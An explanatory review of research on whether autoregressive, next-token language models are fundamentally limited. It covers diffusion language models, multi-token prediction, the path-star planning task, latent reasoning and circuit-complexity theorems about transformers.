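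A finished proof does not show how often Claude went wrong while producing it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* shows more of the process in a similar project, in which dozens of Claude agents translated a known proof into 13 million lines of Lean. They produced about six billion tokens, or some 460 per line of the finished proof. A line of code is usually much shorter than that, so most of the tokens must have been reasoning, failed attempts and other work that did not end up in the proof. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared graph of theorem statements, from which each agent could pick what to prove next. This is much like the division into short segments that Liao recommends, and the agents still ran on a language model.

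Such a system can succeed because the agents never have to redo a theorem that Lean has accepted, so the work grows in proportion to the number of theorems. The final Fermat proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. Suppose each attempt at a theorem succeeds half the time. If the agents tried each theorem once with no checking, the chance of getting all of them right would be 1 in 2²⁹⁵⁰⁰. If Lean rejects every failed attempt and the agents try again, they need about 59,000 attempts on average.

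If Claude generates its text autoregressively, as is commonly assumed, the Riemann proof therefore refutes the claim that systems built on autoregressive models cannot produce very long, exactly correct work. It does not test what such a model can do alone, because Claude had help from an expert as well as the checker. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* described months of repeated, expert-guided work. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he steered the project to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Whether this counts as the "major redesign" that LeCun asked for is partly a question of words, but he has in mind a replacement for token-by-token generation, which this system still uses.

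Mathematicians working without AI also rely on correcting their mistakes. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year to close it. Anyone who ignored the possibility of correction would have wrongly concluded that he could not complete the proof.

Few tasks have a checker as good as Lean. Programmers use tests, which let some errors through. Chen and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, in which 31% of the solutions counted as successes passed only because the tests were too weak. Repeated attempts against a weak test can select for wrong answers that pass it. A business strategy or a historical essay may have no test at all, so the writer has to notice mistakes unaided. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning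 by reviewing it without outside feedback. LeCun's worry still has merit on such tasks, though the Hanoi result suggests that independent attempts can replace a checker when the task divides into small steps and the model usually gets each one right.

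## Do diffusion language models escape the objections to autoregression?

Diffusion language models fill in or correct a text over several passes. They differ from standard LLMs mainly in how they train and generate, so they are a fairly direct test of the claim that writing from left to right holds language models back. If they fail where standard LLMs fail, writing from left to right is probably not the cause.

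### How masked diffusion works

The most common kind is masked diffusion, which Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, explain step by step. For each training text, the training program picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, and blanks out each token with probability t. The network sees the remaining tokens, including those that come after a blank, and predicts the missing ones. The training loss is the average, over many texts and masking rates, of

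(1/t) × Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the blanks. Dividing by t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the loss just because they have more blanks.

For example, with t = 0.5, the blanks in the sentence "the cat sat down" might fall on "cat" and "down". If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 and "down" a probability of 0.5, the two errors are 1.61 and 0.69. Dividing their sum, 2.30, by 0.5 gives 4.61, or 1.15 per token. The next time the sentence comes up, other words will be missing, so the network learns to predict each word from many different selections of the others.

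To generate text, the model starts from a row of blanks. It predicts all of them at once, but the sampler (the procedure that picks the tokens) keeps only the prediction with the highest confidence and leaves the rest blank for the next pass. A run might go like this:

| Pass | Text before the pass | Token revealed | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | _ _ _ _ | "the" in position 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | the _ _ _ | "down" in position 4 | 0.3 |
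| 3 | the _ _ down | "sat" in position 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | the _ sat down | "cat" in position 2 | 0.2 |

The sampler can also reveal several tokens per pass, which makes diffusion models fast, but it draws those tokens independently. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell". If "she sells" and "they sell" are equally likely, each of the four words gets a probability of 0.5 in its position, so half of the pairs drawn in one pass will be ungrammatical.

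### A different order, but still a chain of choices

Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.0144. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) proves that this product is the exact probability that the sampler produces the sentence. The rule that picks the next position depends only on what is already visible and involves no chance, so the sampler always produces a given sentence in the same order. The other orders of filling in the four words, of which there are 23 even with one word per pass, have probability zero and add nothing to the total.

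A masked diffusion model with a fixed unmasking rule also factors the probability of a text into a product of conditional probabilities, like an autoregressive model, but in an order that adapts to the text. LeCun's error formula does not depend on left-to-right order. If each revealed token has some chance of ruining the answer, and the sampler can never change a token, the chance of success shrinks in the same way as the answer gets longer.

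Diffusion could still lower the error rate, because the model can settle the easy tokens first and use context from both sides. But the freedom to choose an order may matter less in practice than it seems. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* that confidence-based sampling effectively becomes left-to-right generation.

Many practical systems also bring back part of the left-to-right order on purpose. In block diffusion, which Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Block Diffusion*, the model divides the text into blocks, finishes one block by diffusion and then moves on to the next:

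p(text) = p(block 1) × p(block 2 | block 1) × p(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) × …

Generating text block by block lets the model write texts of any length and reuse its computations for finished blocks, neither of which plain masked diffusion allows. The block size can range from one token, which makes the model autoregressive, to the whole text, which makes it an ordinary masked diffusion model.

### Samplers that can revise

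Plain masked diffusion cannot revise a token after generating it. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute this to training, in which the network only fills in blanks and is never given a wrong token to replace. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026), a paper on image generation, gives this as the reason that errors accumulate in masked models. A proper test of LeCun's argument therefore needs a sampler that can revise tokens.

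The simplest method is remasking, in which the sampler turns some revealed tokens back into blanks so that the model can fill them in again with more context. Kuleshov and colleagues measured its effect with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04, while remasking scored 0.40 with 1,024 passes and 0.66 with 4,096. Revising tokens helps, but the autoregressive model in the comparison scored 0.76 without it.

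Random remasking is inefficient because it also discards correct tokens. The obvious improvement is to remask only the tokens that the model now finds improbable, but researchers disagree about whether that works. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) argues that a masked model's confidence in tokens it has already revealed is a poor guide to their quality, because training never calibrated it for this. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) defends the same probability as arguably the most direct signal available. Being able to change tokens helps a model little if it can't tell which ones are wrong, and standard LLMs have a similar problem when they review their own reasoning without outside feedback.

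Another method, from *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), trains one network both to fill in blanks and to correct the errors in complete texts that it produced itself. This change in training addresses the complaint that imitation learning never shows a model how to recover from its mistakes, but the change doesn't require diffusion.

Uniform-state diffusion uses no blanks. During training, random words replace some tokens, and the network learns to restore the original text. Since any word might be wrong, the model can change any position in any pass. This kind of model is the furthest from the one LeCun criticised, and it takes more compute to train.

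Block diffusion limits all these methods. *Set Diffusion* (2026) points out that the model must finish each block before it starts the next, so it can't edit at arbitrary positions. With blocks of 32 tokens, a model can fix a mistake in the current sentence, but if it made a wrong assumption three paragraphs earlier, it has to correct that in later text, as a standard LLM does.

### What diffusion costs to train

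In the best-known comparison, *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), masked diffusion models needed about 16 times as much computation as standard autoregressive models to reach the same error. The study trained transformers of both kinds in many sizes on the same text, with five budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and found the best size for each budget. The error of both kinds fell at a similar rate as the budget grew.

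Part of that gap came from how they measured it. A diffusion model's training loss is only an upper bound on its true error, and it averages over random orders that practical samplers don't use. Turok and colleagues computed the exact error of the models that Nie and colleagues had released, revealing one token at a time from left to right. At the largest budget, the gap fell from 15.9 times to 9.4 times.

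In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) then repeated the study with about 1,700 new models in ten variants. On the old measure, full-sequence diffusion needed 17.8 times the computation of an autoregressive model. With the exact error under confidence-based unmasking, the figure was 12.8, so a diffusion model trained with 10²⁰ operations did as well as an autoregressive one trained with about 8 × 10¹⁸. They also trained block diffusion models, some with the usual single network and others with an encoder-decoder, which splits the layers between one network that reads the finished text and another that fills in the current block.

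| Tokens per block | Extra computation, single network | Extra computation, encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (whole sequence) | 12.8× | not tested |
| 32 | 9.6× | 7.8× |
| 16 | 7.8× | 6.3× |
| 8 | 5.9× | 4.6× |
| 4 | 4.1× | 3.0× |

The gap narrows steadily as the model becomes more autoregressive. The headline figure of 3.0 combines small blocks with a new architecture, and the single-network column shows the effect of block size more cleanly. Arriola and colleagues had already tested the end of the scale. With blocks of one token and every token masked in training, their model reached a perplexity of 22.88, the same as an autoregressive model. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average error per token, so lower is better.)

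Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language. Another possible explanation is that learning many orders at once is hard, and left to right is easier only because it is a single order. A block of 4 tokens has only 15 possible patterns of blanks, while a block of 32 has more than four billion. Training a model in some other fixed order would help to separate the two explanations.

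Some evidence suggests that left-to-right order works better even for models trained on every order. Turok and colleagues used LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, to score the answers to multiple-choice questions. Its average accuracy was 58.5% when it revealed tokens from left to right and 56.8% when it revealed the highest-confidence tokens first.

Uniform-state diffusion models, which can revise their output most freely, needed more compute than masked diffusion models. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that matching an autoregressive model takes about 23 times as much compute with uniform-state diffusion, and about 14 times as much with masked diffusion using an improved training loss. Both figures use upper bounds on the error, which are not strictly comparable between the two types of diffusion model.

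Some designers now borrow directly from autoregression. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) starts a diffusion model from autoregressive weights and adds a next-token loss, because this makes training faster and more stable. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a hybrid with a perplexity of 22.36 on a standard collection of news sentences, slightly better than the 22.83 of an earlier autoregressive transformer.

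These claims are all about how much compute diffusion models need. Needing more by a constant factor of 3 or even 18 does not show that there is anything they cannot do. The studies are also small. Wang and colleagues used a single random seed and checked the gap only up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Still, the studies do not support critics who expected models to learn better from text without left-to-right generation, at least when there is plenty of text.

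### When text is scarce

The ranking changes when models have to train on the same text many times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that autoregressive models lead at first, but diffusion models overtake them after enough repetitions. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same crossover with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained about 150 times on the same 10 billion tokens of Python code. This could become a practical advantage for diffusion models as developers run short of new text.

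Two later studies suggest that the advantage has little to do with the order of generation. A model trained repeatedly on the same text tends to memorise it, and random blanks make this harder because the input is rarely exactly the same twice. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The standard autoregressive model averaged 46.8% accuracy on six benchmarks, and the diffusion model averaged 48.1%. An autoregressive model that still predicted the next token, but from text with random blanks, reached 48.0%. Ordinary remedies for memorisation did better still. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, gave 50.0% when set higher than usual, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, gave 51.3%.

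Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters had a lower error than an autoregressive one, 3.60 against 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's error was 3.48 and the autoregressive model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two are about level. Ni and colleagues had reported that adding noise to the inputs or weights of autoregressive models did not close the gap, but Xu and colleagues point out that this comparison kept weight decay at the usual, weak setting. Adding random blanks on top of strong weight decay brought a small extra benefit, equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text, and autoregressive models can benefit from them too.

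*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, March 2026) adds little evidence. Vicentino trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of children's stories. The autoregressive model began to overfit after 14,000 of the 20,000 training steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. This may be the same memorisation effect, since the full training run made between six and seven passes over the data. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and Vicentino trained each model only once.

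The most striking difference was in variety. Of the autoregressive model's stories, 99.8% began with the word "Once", while 93% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. But Vicentino sampled the diffusion model with a penalty on repetition and at a higher starting temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. These settings could account for much of the difference. Some of the diffusion stories also start in the middle of a scene, so the added variety is not clearly an improvement in every case.

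### Speed and quality of current systems

Diffusion models have become practical products, mainly because they are fast. Kuleshov and colleagues compare three families whose weights are public:

| Family | Parameters | Tokens per block | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8 to 100 billion | 32 | trained from scratch |
| Gemma Diffusion (Google) | 26 billion | 256 | an autoregressive Gemma model |
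| Nemotron Diffusion (NVIDIA) | 3 to 35 billion | 16 | autoregressive Mistral and Nemotron models |

NVIDIA reports two to eight times the output speed of comparable autoregressive models, at comparable quality. Mercury, a commercial model from Inception, generates more than 1,000 tokens per second for each user on standard graphics chips. Kuleshov and colleagues say it matches the quality of frontier models optimised for speed, but Kuleshov also co-wrote the Mercury paper, and models optimised for speed are not the strongest. Vicentino mentions a fivefold gain in speed for Gemini Diffusion, which Google announced in 2025.

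These systems show that useful language models need not generate one token at a time. They are weaker evidence about whether diffusion makes a model more capable. All three public families generate text in blocks, and two of them reuse what an autoregressive model had already learned. Kuleshov and colleagues also note that nobody has yet trained a diffusion model with the size, computation and data of the leading autoregressive models. They leave open whether diffusion can improve "raw intelligence" as well as speed.

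### Do diffusion models fail at different things?

If left-to-right generation causes the failings that critics complain about, diffusion models should do better at tasks that need planning or revision. The clearest evidence that they do comes from Sudoku, where a digit in the first row may depend on clues in the last. Bertolani and colleagues tested several diffusion models and the autoregressive Qwen3-8B on these puzzles. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model that works on the whole sequence at once, solved 75%, LLaDA solved 46%, and Qwen3-8B solved 8%. The diffusion models that worked in blocks from left to right solved between 1% and 28%, so the advantage mostly disappeared.

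Dream started from the weights of an autoregressive model, so next-token training had not prevented the network from learning Sudoku. The freedom to fill in cells in any order is a plausible reason for its success, but Dream also trained on another 580 billion tokens, and no test compared the two ways of generating using the same weights. Sudoku also suits diffusion unusually well, because the answer has a fixed length and its cells have no natural reading order. An LLM could solve it by writing a short search program, as several models did for the Tower of Hanoi.

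Dream did worse than Qwen3-8B on most other tasks, including programming, general knowledge and translation. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, it scored 78% against Qwen3-8B's 87%, and it used about 1,200 times as much computation because it ran the whole network over the whole text in every pass. The two models had different training data, so the gap in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of diffusion, but the results show no sign of a general gain in reasoning.

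When Bertolani and colleagues made Dream and LLaDA generate longer sequences, with one pass for each token, accuracy on mathematics and programming mostly levelled off or fell beyond 256 to 512 tokens. Translation got worse almost throughout, which they attribute partly to accumulating errors. This evidence is limited because they set the length in advance, and a short translation doesn't need a thousand positions. Still, the results are the opposite of what one would expect if diffusion had stopped errors from accumulating.

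Sahoo and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of reasoning. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same 2.1 trillion tokens, fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, and made them all write GSM8K answers from left to right. The uniform-state diffusion model got 65.8% right, the autoregressive model 62.9% and the masked diffusion model 58.8%. The difference between the first two is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. If it is real, it must come from the training, since all the models generated in the same order. The autoregressive model beat every diffusion model on the other six benchmarks, by 19 percentage points on easy science questions.

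Training in many orders seems to fix one known failure, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails when asked what B is. Nie and colleagues report that a masked diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters overcame it, while the much larger autoregressive models Llama-2 and GPT-3 did not. This supports criticism of next-token training, which teaches a model to predict in only one direction, more than criticism of writing one token at a time.

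The evidence so far suggests that left-to-right generation is not the main cause of the failings critics complain about. Diffusion models trained on similar text have broadly the same strengths and weaknesses as standard LLMs, they need less compute to train as they become more autoregressive, and even with remasking they have not overtaken autoregressive models in general writing. The narrow critique still partly applies to tasks such as Sudoku, where the parts of an answer constrain one another in every direction and the model has to produce the answer directly.

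## Do multi-token training and latent reasoning remove the faults blamed on next-token prediction?

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics often confuse token-by-token writing with next-token training. LeCun's error formula is about writing and assumes that training has already produced a good predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task on which next-token training fails to produce one.

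### The path-star task

In the path-star task, several paths of equal length lead away from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out the right path. Suppose the start is 1, the goal is 9, and there are two paths:

1 → 5 → 8 → 3

1 → 6 → 2 → 9

The answer is 1, 6, 2, 9. The only decision is whether to go to 5 or 6 first. This is easy to work out backwards, because only 2 leads to 9 and only 6 leads to 2.

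During next-token training, the model receives the beginning of the correct answer as input. When it has to predict the 2, it already has "1, 6" and only needs to look up where 6 leads. The same kind of lookup gives the 9. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The lookup is much simpler than tracing a path backwards, so the model learns it early. After that, the later tokens produce almost no error, so the model learns almost nothing more from them.

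The model can then go wrong only in choosing between 5 and 6. To choose correctly, it has to learn the whole backward procedure at once, because a procedure with one wrong step does no better than a guess. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there are 10⁵ combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions, that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

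They trained a small transformer, the pretrained transformer GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model on 200,000 graphs of each shape. On new graphs of the same shape, all three did about as well as guessing, which is right 1/d of the time when there are d paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Two changes to training helped. Models that learned to write the path backwards, from goal to start, solved the task, even though they still wrote one token at a time. The other change, "teacherless" training, replaces the true answer in the input with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every node without seeing that answer. This worked only on some of the easier graphs. On most of the others, the models could not even fit the training examples.

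The results support a narrow criticism, that next-token training can teach a model a shortcut instead of a plan. The failure is not specific to transformers, since Mamba failed too. Nor is it a general limit of gradient descent or token-by-token writing, since models trained by gradient descent and writing one token at a time succeeded on the reversed answers.

A checker could make up for a model's guessing, but only when the answer requires few guesses. With one choice between two paths, the model needs two attempts on average. If an answer required ten guesses with five options each, and the checker could test only complete answers, the model would need about ten million attempts on average.

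### Is the training objective really to blame?

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and looked for other causes. Models that had to predict only the first node, and so had no later tokens to cheat on, also failed in every run. So the cheat hinders learning of the first step only indirectly, by using up the later tokens that could have taught the model the intermediate steps. The shuffling also matters, since ordinary next-token training succeeded every time when the connections of each path stayed in order and the question came before the graph.

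Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got standard left-to-right transformers to learn the shuffled task with next-token training. In one method, the training question sometimes named a node in the middle of the path. In the example above, a question that names 6 reveals the first step, and one that names 2 requires a single step back, which prepares the model for questions that name 9. Mixing graphs of different sizes also worked. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard to learn because it lacks such easier subproblems, and that Bachmann and Nagarajan's wider worry about planning is unfounded or at least very limited.

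This refutes the claim that next-token training cannot teach the task. Real text also contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so the path-star task may be unusually unfavourable. But none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest had only five paths or 15 nodes per path. Some of the methods, such as hiding parts of the true answer during training, also change what Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed.

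In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a milder change than teacherless training. In multi-token prediction, the model still receives the true text so far but must predict the next several tokens instead of one. On graphs with two five-node paths, the model trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data it had. The model trained to predict two tokens at a time reached 100% with 500,000 examples. Both models wrote their answers one token at a time.

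Huang and colleagues explain the difference with the shortest possible case, a path from the start through one middle node to the goal. The second token to predict is the goal, which the question already contains. Learning to predict this extra token trains the first layer to retrieve the goal, and the second layer then only has to work backwards from the goal to the middle node.

They also tested tree-shaped graphs with a decision at every node, where the lookup cannot reveal the answer. Next-token training now improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which every part of the answer has to fit the others, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when the model trained on seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, an arithmetic game, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

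#### Tasks with many right answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about creative tasks, such as inventing a pun, where the writer has to think of the punchline first. In one of its artificial tasks, the model has to name two siblings and then their parent. The efficient way is to pick a parent and then two of its children. But in next-token training, the model is given both siblings before it has to predict the parent, so it never learns to choose the parent first. Instead it has to learn which children belong together, pair by pair. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent-child links but 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

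The researchers measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding teacherless training raised this share almost fivefold for a 2-billion-parameter model on two of the four tasks. A small diffusion model also beat a next-token transformer of similar size, by up to the same factor.

Nagarajan and colleagues present this as a need for more data and expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. When they trained models to summarise news articles, teacherless training made the summaries only slightly more varied, and only for the larger models. Their argument also leaves out chain of thought, which would let a model write down the parent, or the punchline, before starting its answer.

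### Multi-token prediction in large models

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, tested the method on models with up to 13 billion parameters. A shared transformer feeds n small output networks, called heads, and each predicts a different future token. The training error is

L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), with i running from 1 to n

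With n = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. After training, developers can discard the extra heads and use the model as usual, or keep them to draft several tokens ahead for the main head to check. Drafting this way made generation up to three times as fast.

On the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, the largest multi-token model solved 12% and 17% more problems than a next-token model of the same size. Small models did worse with multi-token training. The largest gain was in a 7-billion-parameter model that read single bytes instead of tokens, which rose from 19.3% to 32.3% on MBPP. This fits the idea that next-token training makes models rely too much on nearby text, because a single byte is usually easy to guess from the few before it.

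The results outside programming were mixed. On multiple-choice questions, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four made the model worse. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the two-token model scored higher after 200 billion training tokens, but the next-token model scored higher after 500 billion.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a version of the method to train a 671-billion-parameter model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares a 229-billion-parameter model trained with and without predicting one extra token. With the extra prediction, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, a difference of only 15 of its 164 problems, and MBPP rose by only 0.6 percentage points. GSM8K rose from 72.3% to 74.0%, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. The gains are modest, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*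 (2025) points out that the test does not account for the extra training time.

DeepSeek's version is also a poor test of Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. The part of the network that predicts the second token receives the true first token as input. On a path-star graph, it could therefore use the same lookup as an ordinary next-token model.

The developers of GLM and Qwen3-Next, among others, have also adopted DeepSeek's design, according to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). But multi-token training does not always help. *KORMo* (2025) reports that next-token training did better overall for a small model trained on 60 billion tokens. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, Teoh (2026) found that part of the training signal from the extra tokens is mostly noise, which interferes more with learning as models grow.

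Models trained on next-token prediction also learn some information about later tokens. In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) got ordinary next-token models to predict several future tokens at once without changing their weights. If next-token training were the main obstacle to planning in large models, replacing it would probably bring larger and more consistent gains than it has.

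Multi-token prediction changes only the training objective. It keeps the transformer, the training text, gradient descent and usually token-by-token generation. Its success on small planning tasks where next-token training fails is therefore evidence that the objective caused those failures, rather than transformers or gradient descent.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A chain of thought forces a model to turn each step of its reasoning into words. Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps as vectors inside the network. (Theorems that compare what the two can compute belong with the other results on transformer limits.)

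*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model reasons for a set number of steps without writing tokens. At each of these steps, the model's next input is the vector from its last layer, which it would normally use to pick a token. This vector can keep several options open, whereas picking a token would commit the model to one. In one logic puzzle, the model first gave one branch the highest probability, 0.33, and a step later gave 0.87 to a node in a different branch.

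Training starts with ordinary written reasoning, then replaces the written steps with vectors in stages, beginning with the first step. The model still trains on next-token error for the remaining text. Hao and colleagues compared several GPT-2-based variants on GSM8K and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through a network of facts.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
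| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, meaningless "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut's advantage on ProsQA is weak evidence that words hold reasoning back. The model did almost as well when its vectors were replaced with pause tokens or left out, so most of the gain came from gradually removing the written steps during training. On GSM8K, the vectors added ten percentage points over pause tokens, but written reasoning was still better. Without written reasoning to learn from, Coconut did no better than a model that answered directly.

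Recurrent-depth models instead loop through some of their layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers that read the input, four that it can repeat as often as needed, and two that produce the next-token probabilities. With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, so the model learned to work with different amounts of computation.

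Huginn's loop removes the fixed number of steps per token that LeCun objected to, but keeps transformer layers, next-token training and token-by-token writing. On GSM8K, where it also wrote out its reasoning, Huginn scored 0% with one pass through the loop and about 35% with 32. In an earlier comparison, after 180 billion training tokens, the looped model scored 9.0% and a version without repetition scored 1.8%. But the looped model ran each token through over 16 times as many layers, so the comparison does not show that loops beat an ordinary transformer with the same amount of computation. OLMo 2, an ordinary transformer with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training data, scored 62%.

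Loops have not replaced written reasoning so far. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked inside Huginn as it did arithmetic and found little sign of step-by-step reasoning, though the method could have missed it. On GSM8K, adding repetitions did not make up for leaving out the written steps. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) also notes that every repetition adds delay and, in standard implementations, increases memory use.

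### Tiny networks that solve ARC-AGI puzzles

Two much smaller networks also reason in vectors, but they use no text and train directly on puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) has 27 million parameters and solved about 40% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark. It passes a puzzle repeatedly through two transformer modules, one updating less often than the other, and outputs the whole answer grid at once, which it can then refine in further rounds. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025), replaces the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

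The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on hidden tasks in 2025, and the model scored 32%. When the foundation replaced the model's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the transformer came within about five percentage points of that score. The rounds of refinement and the training data mattered more. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to the puzzles, and the network kept most of its score when it trained on those examples alone.

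Both networks learn by gradient descent, so their scores are evidence against the claim that no gradient-trained network can solve such puzzles. The scores are weaker evidence against Chollet, who criticises networks that stay static after training, because these networks had adjusted their weights to each test puzzle's examples. The scores also show little about the effect of next-token training, because the networks differ from LLMs in data, output and size as well as objective.

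## What do the theorems about transformer limits prove?

LeCun's complaint that LLMs take a constant number of computational steps between input and output can be stated precisely in mathematical terms. Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute. Their results concern expressivity, which is what a network could compute with the best possible weights, whether or not training finds them.

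### Circuits and the class TC⁰

The proofs compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. With enough hardware, gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth determines how long the circuit takes.

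Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists sort problems into classes by how fast the circuits have to grow. In the first three classes below, the number of gates may grow like a power of n, such as n³.

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates | are all the bits 1? |
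| TC⁰ | the same, plus majority gates | are most of the bits 1? |
| NC¹ | depth in proportion to log n, two inputs per gate | where does a shuffled object end up? |
| P | any computation whose running time is at most a power of n | is there a route between two points on a map? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ equals P.

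*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the main result, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, answering in one pass, recognises only languages in TC⁰. A language here is a set of strings, and a model recognises it by answering yes to exactly those strings. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside the network has at most c × log n bits for some constant c, which is enough to write down the position of any token.

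The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. The hardest part to replace is attention, which averages up to n numbers, but circuits with majority gates can compute that average in a fixed depth. Stacking a fixed number of layers then gives a circuit of fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone uses, so more precise arithmetic would not remove the limit.

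### Tracking shuffled objects

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5. The ball is now in position 5. If the same two swaps had happened in the opposite order, it would be in position 3. Because the order matters, counting the swaps of each kind is not enough to locate the ball. The final state of a light switch is easier to work out, because it depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a TC⁰ circuit can determine by counting.

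David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five or more objects is NC¹-complete. *(How) Do Language Models Track State? (2025)* explains that this means any other state-tracking problem in NC¹ can be converted into this one. If a TC⁰ circuit could track the cups through every sequence of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. The claim that a transformer cannot track the cups in one pass therefore depends on the two classes being different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

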